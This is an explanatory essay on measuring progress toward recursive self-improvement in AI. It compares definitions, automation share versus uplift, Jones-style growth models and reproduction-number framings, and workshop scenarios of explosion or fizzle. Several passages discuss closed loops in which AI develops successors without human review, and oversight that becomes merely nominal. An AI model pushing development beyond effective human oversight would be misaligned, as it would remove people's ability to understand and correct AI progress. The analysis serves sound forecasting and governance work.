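# Measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement in AI

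## What recursive self-improvement would mean in practice

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. For decades it was a thought experiment for philosophers and futurists. It became a practical matter in the 2020s, when AI companies began using their own models to write code, run experiments and produce training material for later models. Companies, researchers and governments now want to know how far the process has gone, but they disagree about what would count as RSI, which causes much of the confusion over the figures.

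Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, explained "recursive" in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) with a family tree. To find all of someone's ancestors, you ask who the parents are, then ask the same question about the parents, and so on. In the AI version, which moves down the tree to descendants, a developer asks an AI system to build a better one, then asks the better one to build its own successor. Zittrain cautioned that somebody has to decide what "better" means at each step, and that people may end up giving that job to the AI as well.

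### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good published the original argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) opens its dated catalogue of terms with that line.

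The first half of Good's argument is hard to fault, since a machine that beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. The second half needs a premise that Good left unstated, that each gain in intelligence brings a large enough gain in the ability to find the next one. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out a version of this premise in 2010 and called it the proportionality thesis. It could easily be false. Suppose each machine is 10% better at design than the last, but each improvement is twice as hard to find as the one before. Then each new machine takes longer to arrive, so machines keep improving but there is no intelligence explosion.

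Good also began with a machine already far above human level, whereas the present discussion begins much lower, with systems that do some parts of AI research well and others badly. He had no particular mechanism in mind, and as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, his idea concerned feedback in technological development and did not require a single program that rewrites its own code. That narrower idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the term. According to Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Yudkowsky used it in 2008 to mean an AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Lermen thinks people should keep that meaning and call the rest automated AI research, but usage has broadened to include both.

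### How developers make a frontier model

Most of the work of making a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, happens before the big training run. Say a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at long mathematical proofs. She designs an experiment that trains two small models with the same computing power but different data mixes. Someone writes the code, reserves the chips and monitors the runs for crashes. Then she has to work out whether any gain is real and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger. Most ideas fail at some point in this process, and the rest go into the recipe for the next model.

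*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how human-level AI might lead to superintelligence, describes the usual stages of training. The developer first trains a large network to predict text and other human-made data, then tunes it in further rounds, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. These later rounds have begun to use as much computing power as the first stage, or more. The developer then freezes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After release, the model generally stays the same, and improvements come in the next model.

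There is no settled list of the tasks involved. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide who gets computing power. Research engineers write code, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets. The report also cites a small interview study with six categories: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The work also includes chores that no benchmark covers. The Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised.

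The process depends on researchers, data and compute (the computing power used to run experiments, train models and run the AI systems that help). AI can do some of the researchers' work. It can also generate some of the data; an employee at the workshop described using internal tools to make around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Compute is harder to replace. *From AGI to ASI* points out that even AI systems doing research at superhuman speed would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Experiments also tend to get larger over time.

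AI currently does best in the middle of this chain and worst at its two ends. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing what to pursue. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published that November, similarly reported that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results deserve follow-up.

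### Three definitions in use

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, complains that people use "recursive self-improvement" for everything from a productivity boost for human researchers to an AI that improves itself unaided. He is right, and the term has at least three meanings in current use.

The broad definition of recursive self-improvement covers any contribution by AI to better AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, uses the term similarly, for AI systems "contributing to their own improvement". *From AGI to ASI* adds that the improved systems must then contribute even more to research, but does not require any particular degree of independence. Weak loops already exist under this definition, such as software that searches for better network designs.

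Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". AISI similarly uses the term for full automation with no human intervention, and calls anything short of that "AI R&D automation". Nobody claims that this has happened, and Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet".

Under the acceleration definition, each generation of AI shortens the time to the next because it is better than the last one at building its successor. *ReSI* (2026) repeats a related distinction by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy between systems that improve within a fixed method and recursive ones, in which each new version is better at optimising later versions.

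The same person can switch between these definitions within weeks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, which defines recursive self-improvement in terms of autonomy. According to Cunningham's catalogue, Clark distinguished two versions in his newsletter the same month. In the "maximalist" version, an AI designs its own successor. The "prosaic" version, which doesn't require such an AI, is a compounding speedup in the companies' productivity and is close to the acceleration definition.

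### Four quantities that people confuse

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This figure is an automation share, the fraction of AI research work that AI does by some stated count. It does not measure how far the company has progressed toward recursive self-improvement. The count here is lines of code, which come from one kind of task among many, and the share would be different if it were based on hours or decisions.

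Uplift is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than the same researcher would without it. A small invented example shows how far it can drift from the share. A project takes ten weeks: four of writing and fixing code, three of waiting for experiments to run, three of deciding what to try and making sense of what came back. Now AI takes over all the coding and finishes it in no time worth counting. Its share of the code is 100%. The project still takes six weeks, so it goes about 1.7 times as fast. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work speeds up by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

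1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

and with *p* at 0.4, even an infinite *s* gives only 1/0.6. Anthropic says it has met the effect already: as the volume of code grew, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

If the researcher uses the three weeks of waiting to start a second project, her uplift could be higher than 1.7. But if the company has a fixed number of chips and all her colleagues start second projects too, the queue for chips gets longer, and the company gains less than its staff feel they are gaining. The pace of progress, or the rate at which AI capabilities improve, is therefore a third quantity. It also rises for reasons unrelated to AI's help, such as a larger chip budget or more staff. AI-attributable acceleration is only the part of the rise caused by AI's work in research.

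The last quantity, feedback strength, is the hardest to observe. It is how much an improvement in AI raises the rate of further improvement, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) explains why this differs from ordinary usefulness. Feedback requires the research process itself to improve. An AI tool that makes training cheaper has improved a product, but the process that found the saving may be no more efficient than before.

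Suppose a company's staff, chips and data stay constant, and each new generation of model has been taking it twelve months to make. With AI's help, the next one takes six. Later generations might also take six months each, if better AI only just offsets the growing difficulty of research. The intervals might instead shrink to 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty, or lengthen to 8, 11 and 15 months if it grows more slowly. An observer who has seen only the drop from twelve months to six can't tell which pattern will follow, even though that is when people most want to know.

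*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) represents feedback strength as a "recursive reproduction number", modeled on the number epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow. According to the paper, self-amplification starts when this number crosses a threshold, whatever level of intelligence the AI has reached by then. Naam estimates that the current feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

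### Three cases

The definitions come apart quickly once they meet concrete situations. "Yes" in the table means that the case counts as recursive self-improvement.

| Case | Broad definition | Autonomy definition | Acceleration definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes nearly all the code, but progress keeps its old pace | Yes | No | No |
| AI does all the research, but each gain is harder than the last | Yes | Yes | No, unless AI improves faster than the difficulty grows |
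| Humans approve every step, but progress has doubled | Yes, if AI did part of the work | No | Only if AI caused the rise and the intervals keep shrinking |

The first case has a high automation share and apparently nothing else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states the general rule that more AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. But if research gets harder every year, a steady pace may be an achievement, because the pace might have dropped without AI. Toner and colleagues define AI R&D automation as any use of AI that "accelerates progress". Whether this case meets even that loose definition depends on what would have happened without AI, which a chart of benchmark scores cannot show.

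The second case is awkward for the autonomy definition. It meets all of Anthropic's and AISI's conditions, since each system designs the next without human involvement, yet progress may become very slow. *From AGI to ASI* says the loop may peter out, perhaps because nobody can build tests good enough to steer it, or the resources needed to sustain it may grow explosively. Toner and colleagues distinguish two dangers of automating AI research, that people lose the ability to understand and control it, and that they lose the time to react. A fully automated laboratory that gets slower every year poses the first danger in full but hardly poses the second. The autonomy definition therefore suits people concerned about losing control, while the acceleration definition suits those concerned about having too little time to react.

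The third case reverses this, and it is the one nearest to current events. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, takes that as good evidence of "weak recursion", where a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as iron tools were for ironworkers and railways were for laying more track. Of "strong recursion", where a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor, the essay finds almost no evidence, and it asks who specified all those well-specified tasks. Probably people did. That answers a claim of autonomy well enough. It does less against a claim of acceleration, since a doubled pace with humans in charge still halves the time everyone else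 has to prepare. (Whether AI caused the doubling is a separate dispute, and some critics credit the growing spending on compute.)

"Humans approve every step" can also describe very different levels of oversight. A reviewer who reads ten changes a day exercises judgement, while one who approves two thousand a day provides only nominal oversight. Toner and colleagues expect automation to push toward nominal oversight, with fewer outputs that people can readily follow and less time to look at them.

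### Grading the steps in between

Nearly everything of current interest lies between a coding assistant and a fully automated laboratory, so several groups have tried to define the stages in between.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) give the most detailed scheme in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which sorts 1,250 research papers from 2024 to 2026. They distinguish three degrees of "loop closure" according to who or what validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, as in ordinary AI-assisted coding. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite or a proof checker accepts or rejects changes, while people audit the outcomes and control release. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

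Chen and colleagues also ask what is being improved: a system's behaviour in use, its training, the evaluator that scores it, or the research process itself. Combining these questions gives their main distinction. "Bounded self-refinement" improves a system against a fixed, outside standard, while "open-ended" recursive self-improvement also changes the standard or the improvement process. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study the bounded kind, mostly with a human on the loop. This finding covers only published research, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the most advanced work happens inside companies and is visible only as far as those companies publish it.

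Loop closure is separate from speed. A program that tunes its own settings overnight can run in a closed loop and have no practical importance, while the pace doubles in the third case above, which has the lowest degree of closure.

Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a Chinese commentary, offers a plainer five-level scale: routine assistance; automatic optimisation towards a fixed target; systems that propose their own hypotheses and modify structure; systems that carry out most of the research process; and full recursive self-improvement. The scale is easy to use, but the fourth level requires someone to decide how to measure the share of research that is automated before they can say whether it is "most of the process".

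RAND's October 2026 taxonomy covers what Sarma and colleagues call "RSI-relevant activity", which includes partial automation. They judge that today's systems are well short of full automation. Several companies report that AI generates most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successor. They also note that no company systematically reports the share of work that is automated, how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. The last measure would be the most informative, because human researchers are still thought to be better than AI at coming up with ideas.

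The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit, treats recursive self-improvement as a question of where to draw a line. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* says that people broadly agree on the need for a new kind of oversight but not on its form. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations seems right, because the same model can draft code for a reviewer in one set-up and launch training runs unattended in another. A line based only on the model's abilities would put both on the same side.

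Another approach defines milestones by what would happen if the humans or the AIs were removed from a field. Cunningham's catalogue includes three of these from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. AI reaches adequacy when removing all the humans would no longer stop the field's output entirely. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the humans would, and supremacy when removing the humans would speed progress up. Because these milestones are about output, nobody needs to agree on how to count tasks. No company is going to run these thought experiments in full, although a day when its models are offline must give it some idea of how much removing the AIs would slow progress.

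### Is there a "self" that improves?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects to the term itself, questioning what the "self" is when AI agents today are many copies of the same trained model. If their output were fed back as input, with nothing coming in from outside, he expects it would build into noise, as sound does when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. Real improvement needs variety and a signal that tells better from worse. Salvaggio grants that models have become strong at code and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer, but denies that this carries over to the rest of research. He cites an experiment in which agents tackled research questions from human-written papers that had not yet been published. The agents managed the engineering but, by his account, failed to take feedback or abandon approaches that plainly weren't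 working.

In recursive self-improvement, the "self" is the developer together with its AI systems, people, data and chips, not a single model. *From AGI to ASI*, which appeared some months before Salvaggio's essay, explains in a footnote that it uses "self" structurally, to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* likewise describes many specialised tools, each automating some routine task, rather than a monolithic entity that modifies itself. A model can also improve its successor without changing the successor's code or design, because its proofs, programs and worked solutions can become training data.

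If the unit that improves itself includes the people, then every company that uses its own products to make better products qualifies, and the term does not pick out anything unusual until someone measures the feedback strength. A stricter test for smaller systems is whether the thing that changed includes the system that runs the loop. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines the evidence behind published claims of recursive self-improvement, records this for each study. Some research agents would pass. In AIDE², as *ReSI* describes it, each accepted rewrite of the agent becomes the agent that the next round edits. *Auditing the Product* then separates three claims that studies make about such systems: that gains build up from round to round, that the improving process itself gets better, and that improvement accelerates. Evidence that gains build up does not support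 the claim that improvement accelerates.

Salvaggio's point about signals still applies when the unit changes. As long as the unit includes people, they supply the outside judgement that he says a closed loop lacks, so his microphone analogy fits an AI company in 2026 poorly. It better fits the autonomy definition, under which automatic signals replace the people. Chen and colleagues, whom he quotes, found that self-improvement works about as well as the signal behind it, best where a formal proof checker can verify the result and worst where a model grades itself. Their ranking of signals does not cover the choice of which questions deserve an experiment.

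## When the feedback loop would sustain itself

Economists have spent decades modeling how ideas get harder to find in other industries, and most estimates of feedback strength in AI start from one of their equations.

### The growth model

Algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. When *A* doubles, the developer can train an equally good model with half the compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that *A* rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, based on the time it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model. The quantity to explain is the growth rate of *A*, written *g*.

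In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that a technology's growth rate depends on how much research goes into it and how far it has already come. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant that only sets the units, his model is

*g* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*R* is research input, meaning researchers (human or artificial) and the computing they use. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the growth rate, but λ is usually lower because researchers in larger teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate from the same effort by about 29%.

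Human researchers can therefore keep growth steady only if their number keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. When *A* doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

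*g* = *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, growth gets faster as *A* rises, even without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows, even though the research is fully automated. The condition that λ exceeds β expresses Chalmers's proportionality thesis as an inequality between two numbers that people can try to measure.

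*A* describes how efficiently a company can train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently it can run one. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat training and running as two kinds of efficiency, each of which helps improve the other. The combined system can then sustain itself even if the training loop alone is too weak to do so.

### A worked example

Take β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, and suppose that the first doubling of *A* takes a year. The growth rate is now proportional to *A*^0.1, so each doubling of *A* raises it by a factor of 2^0.1, or 1.07, and the next doubling takes about 7% less time. The first three doublings take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months, so an outside observer would probably not notice any acceleration in the first two years. After ten doublings, which take about seven and a half years, *A* is up a thousandfold and the growth rate has doubled.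 The next ten doublings take less than four years, and the ten after that less than two. In this model, *A* becomes infinite after about fifteen years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

Suppose instead that AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and the supply of chips stays fixed. Let *R* be the square root of researchers times experiments, so that both matter equally. Doubling the researchers alone now raises *R* by a factor of only 1.41, and the effective λ drops from 0.6 to 0.3. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(−0.2), so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and the growth rate halves after five doublings. If experiments were a hard limit, so that extra researchers added nothing, the effective λ would be zero and each doubling would take 41%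 longer than the last.

The AI researchers are equally good in all three versions, so you could not find out which version you were in by testing their ability.

Real exponents would not stay constant either. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which the loop sustains itself for a while and then stops. This could happen because some algorithms have limited room for improvement. For example, if the code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double it. Or AI might improve only one of two necessary steps. Once that step uses almost no resources, improving it further barely reduces the total, and further progress depends on improving the other step.

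### The initial jump

Fully automating AI research can speed up progress a lot, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating afterwards. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that soon after full automation a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. That alone would make progress much faster than today. They ask separately whether it would keep accelerating. Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) makes the same distinction and simulates the loop with compute held fixed. Its key parameters include the initial speed-up and the returns to software research. The returns determine whether the pace rises or falls after the initial speed-up.

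*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes an estimate of the jump from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Today's AIs work at about ten times human speed, and they would work nights and weekends, so each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. In the worked example, a fifty-fold rise in research labour immediately raises the pace about tenfold if λ is 0.6. If experiments limit the effective λ to 0.3, the pace rises only about threefold and then declines.

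That declining case deserves more attention than it gets, because a loop that fails to sustain itself could still be one of the larger events in the history of AI. The pace falls back to its level before the jump only after *A* has doubled more than eight times. By then *A* has risen about 350-fold, in little more than half the time it would have taken at the old pace.

### What the numbers give

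We can estimate the ratio λ/β from historical growth rates without knowing either exponent. If *g* has been roughly constant, growth in research input must have just offset the growing difficulty of research. Then λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times the growth rate of *A*, so λ/β is the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*. Economists call this ratio the return to research. Eth and Davidson weigh feedback from better AI against diminishing returns, and their conclusion depends on this ratio.

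Cunningham and colleagues assume that *A* and *R* have both tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1. This puts the simple loop exactly on the boundary, so any bottleneck would move it below and any additional feedback would move it above. But neither growth rate is well known. Estimates of the growth in *A* vary from less than threefold to tenfold a year, and companies do not publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI. The calculation also requires steady growth, which a strong feedback loop would disturb.

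The simple loop assumes that research effort rises one-for-one with *A*. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two links that someone could measure, and their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch's data, a model trained with 2.7 times as much compute scores about 6.5 points higher, and they assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as a gain in compute. A year in which *A* triples then adds about seven points. For growth to be equally fast the following year, those seven points must be enough to triple research effort too. That requires about 15% more research effort per point, in the paper's logarithmic terms. Claude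 Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. The researchers think fourfold is very likely too high, and uplift on human tasks overstates the effect on research as a whole. The calculation is also slightly mismatched, because the fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

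With these numbers, the strength of the loop is about 0.6, and it would need to be 1 for the loop to sustain itself. Naam's factor of five to ten implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Most of the difference could come from the uplift figure. Technical workers surveyed by METR gave a range of 1.4 to 2, and replacing the fourfold uplift with that range gives a strength of roughly 0.14 to 0.28, close to Naam's.

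Other substitutions raise the result. If *A* grows tenfold a year and everything else stays the same, the strength is about 1.2 and the loop sustains itself. Changing one number at a time is crude because the estimates depend on each other. Still, the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on which published estimates are used, and nobody has settled which are right. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would weaken the loop. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

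The paper also suggests a way to check the 15% figure through spending. If a company spends its money efficiently, the share of its research budget that goes to running AI shows how much its research output depends on AI labour. Multiplying that share by the value of a point of capability, measured as an equivalent increase in computing for running AI, gives the extra research effort per point. By older estimates, one point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more of this computing. To reach 15% per point overall, a company would have to spend between half and nearly all of its research budget on running AI. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, but a company could look it up in its accounts.

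In a METR note, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. According to the paper, that link will probably strengthen. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models add.

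### More agents or better agents

Naam argues that improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step, and that full automation does not remove them. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he applies this argument to large groups of AI agents working in parallel. He finds that adding agents speeds up work on many problems but helps much less with harder ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop. He says that models predicting an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains, but concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like. The size of these gains bears directly on λ, because the simple loop converts efficiency into research by running more copies.

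One of the few direct measurements, from METR, supports his view. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, and compared them with people who do this competitively. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but hardly any more once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding them at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. *Lossy self-improvement* argues more broadly that adding agents and compute brings more repetition and loss, and predicts that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

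These results are more informative about adding copies of a given model than about replacing it with a better one, and the feedback loop involves both. A thousand copies of a weak mathematician may never prove a theorem that one strong mathematician proves in a week, so returns to copies could diminish rapidly even if returns to capability are large.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes estimates by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, β is above zero in the model, which makes an explosion less likely, but the loop can still sustain itself as long as λ is larger than β.

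### Are chips the bottleneck?

In the worked example, fixed experiment compute turned an accelerating loop into a slowing one, so whether the loop can sustain itself depends heavily on whether researchers can make do with fewer experiments. They might think harder about each one, test ideas on smaller models or stop unpromising runs early. Economists call this substitution between labour and compute. A huge supply of AI researchers can get around a shortage of chips if substitution is easy, but otherwise they have to wait for compute.

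In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, using changes in the price of researchers relative to compute. They reasoned that if companies readily buy more of whichever has become cheaper, one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If ideas that work at small scale often fail at large scale, researchers must test them on something close to a frontier model, and running more small experiments won't be enough.

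Epoch's Josh You estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Ben Cottier and colleagues put researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of training a frontier model. If labour's contribution to research output matched that share, the effective λ in the worked example would be 0.2 and the loop would die out faster. But spending shares reflect today's scarcity of human researchers and could be very different when AI labour is abundant.

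Training compute could be a separate limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, a fixed amount of compute can benefit from only so much algorithmic progress, so capability would eventually stop rising if companies stopped adding chips. The opposing argument is that researchers found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would look for methods suited to that supply, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The historical data cannot settle this because companies kept adding chips throughout.

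Compute has not stayed fixed in practice. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which buy more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the research loop, and the sum can exceed 1 even when the research loop alone does not. They expect the economic loops to work more slowly. Data centres also depend on local consent, and local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

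### Gain, hardening and delay

A company that doubles its chips and staff may progress much faster without its feedback loop getting any stronger. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows this with a formula for its reproduction number:

reproduction number = χ × *a* / σ

The gain, *a*, is how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity. Only a fraction χ of that gain survives the development process, because some of the AI's work fails evaluation, waits for review or never reaches the next model. Hardening, σ, is the rate at which further progress gets more difficult. When the formula's value is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away. Because the formula does not include the company's overall research speed, a company in this model can progress rapidly while its loop is below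 the threshold, or cross the threshold without any visible change in pace.

The delay between an improvement and its return through a new model limits how fast the loop can amplify anything. Suppose the reproduction number is 1.2 and each successor takes six months. A small lead then takes at least about 1.9 years to double, however many researchers and chips the company adds. Halving the delay halves that time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also treats the delay as central, and argues that growth toward infinity is impossible unless the time around the loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. This rules out only the last stretch of the accelerating example above, in which each doubling takes less time than any training run. The same paper describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

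*Recursive Criticality* also explains how a loop could start and later stop. On a scale where today's capability is 0 and the limit of the current research approach is 1, hardening in the paper's reference case is 2 at 0, 4 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.8. With a surviving gain of 5, the loop would amplify improvements until capability reached 0.6 and then damp them. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start the loop again.

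Several companies can pass the threshold together even if none would alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 on their own, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's published research, software and departing staff. Their combined number is 1.1. Even a thorough assessment of one company could miss this.

All these values are illustrative. Nobody has measured the gain, the surviving fraction or the hardening for a real company, and according to the paper, existing tests do not show how an improvement in AI affects the productivity of later AI development. The delay is the easiest of the paper's main quantities to observe, since companies know when they start work on a model and when they begin using it.

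### Why the same data convinces both sides

At the CSET workshop in July 2025, participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues found that they often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind, and described four:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing fraction of the research, which speeds up the automation of the rest. The productivity boost goes from 20% to tenfold, then to a hundredfold and beyond.
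- **Fizzle:** Automation grows in the same way, but the research yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI never manages some of the tasks, and these go on limiting the pace.
- **Expanding pie:** As AI takes over tasks, researchers find that progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people stay central.

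Explosion corresponds to λ above β, and fizzle to λ below β. In the other two cases, AI labour cannot fully replace human labour, so the simple feedback loop never closes.

Toner and colleagues' most important point is that people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain away evidence against their view. If a leading model cannot reliably use a mouse and keyboard, those who expect slow progress see a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame the software around the model and predict that it will soon catch up. If AI automates a growing share of research tasks, those who expect fast progress see the feedback loop closing, while those who expect slow progress reply that AI is taking the tasks that are easy to specify and check, and that the rest are different in kind. The absence of a bottleneck so far could mean either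 that none exists or that one has not yet started to matter.

Readers disagreed about what METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic showed. *Quickly, There's No Time* took the doubled pace as support for shorter timelines and put the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at slightly below 50%. It also asked why people had needed METR to confirm what the companies were already saying. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, sceptics pointed to spending on compute or objected to how much data Anthropic had redacted. In the growth model, a doubled pace could come from more research input, from an initial jump after automation, or from λ being larger than β. Only the last implies that the acceleration will continue by itself.

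Patel's case for fast progress shows how much the choice of model matters. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, because people can check the results and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. In those fields, AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Someone who holds the Amdahl model can accept that history and still argue, as Salvaggio does, that it does not carry over to the rest of research.

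### Observations that would separate the models

The four models make different predictions, but a benchmark chart shows few of them. The table lists what each model implies as AI's share of the research grows.

| Observation | Explosion | Fizzle | Amdahl's law | Expanding pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per doubling of efficiency, with chips and staff constant | Keeps getting shorter | Gets longer after any initial jump | Stops getting shorter once human tasks set the pace | Could go either way |
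| Work left for people | Disappears | Disappears | The same few tasks remain | New kinds of task keep appearing |
| Effect of removing people late in the process | Little or none | Little or none | Progress nearly stops | Progress slows sharply |

The first row is hard to observe because no company will stop buying chips for the sake of research. Researchers could instead measure how much each new model raises their productivity, using the same method every time, and divide that by the model's gain in capability. A rise from 9% per point toward 15% would support the explosion model whatever happened to the headline pace, while a flat figure over several generations would count against it. Cunningham and colleagues would like randomized trials to be used for this measurement.

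A company could test the compute bottleneck by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI labour in place of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers would help nearly as much as doubling both, compute is not the main limit. If it would do almost nothing, the loop slows as soon as compute stops growing. The answers would be opinions, but from people who make this choice with real budgets.

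For the second row, Toner and colleagues suggest tracking which tasks people still do and how the company splits compute between experiments designed by humans and by AI. A growing share for AI-designed experiments would show that managers trust AI's judgement about what to try, where the Amdahl model predicts a lasting obstacle. They also order research tasks by level, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. They propose timing AI's progress from each level to the next. Shrinking intervals would be evidence for the explosion model, and a long stall for Amdahl's law. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warned that evidence of progress there might arrive only shortly before full automation.

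## Tests of AI systems on AI research tasks

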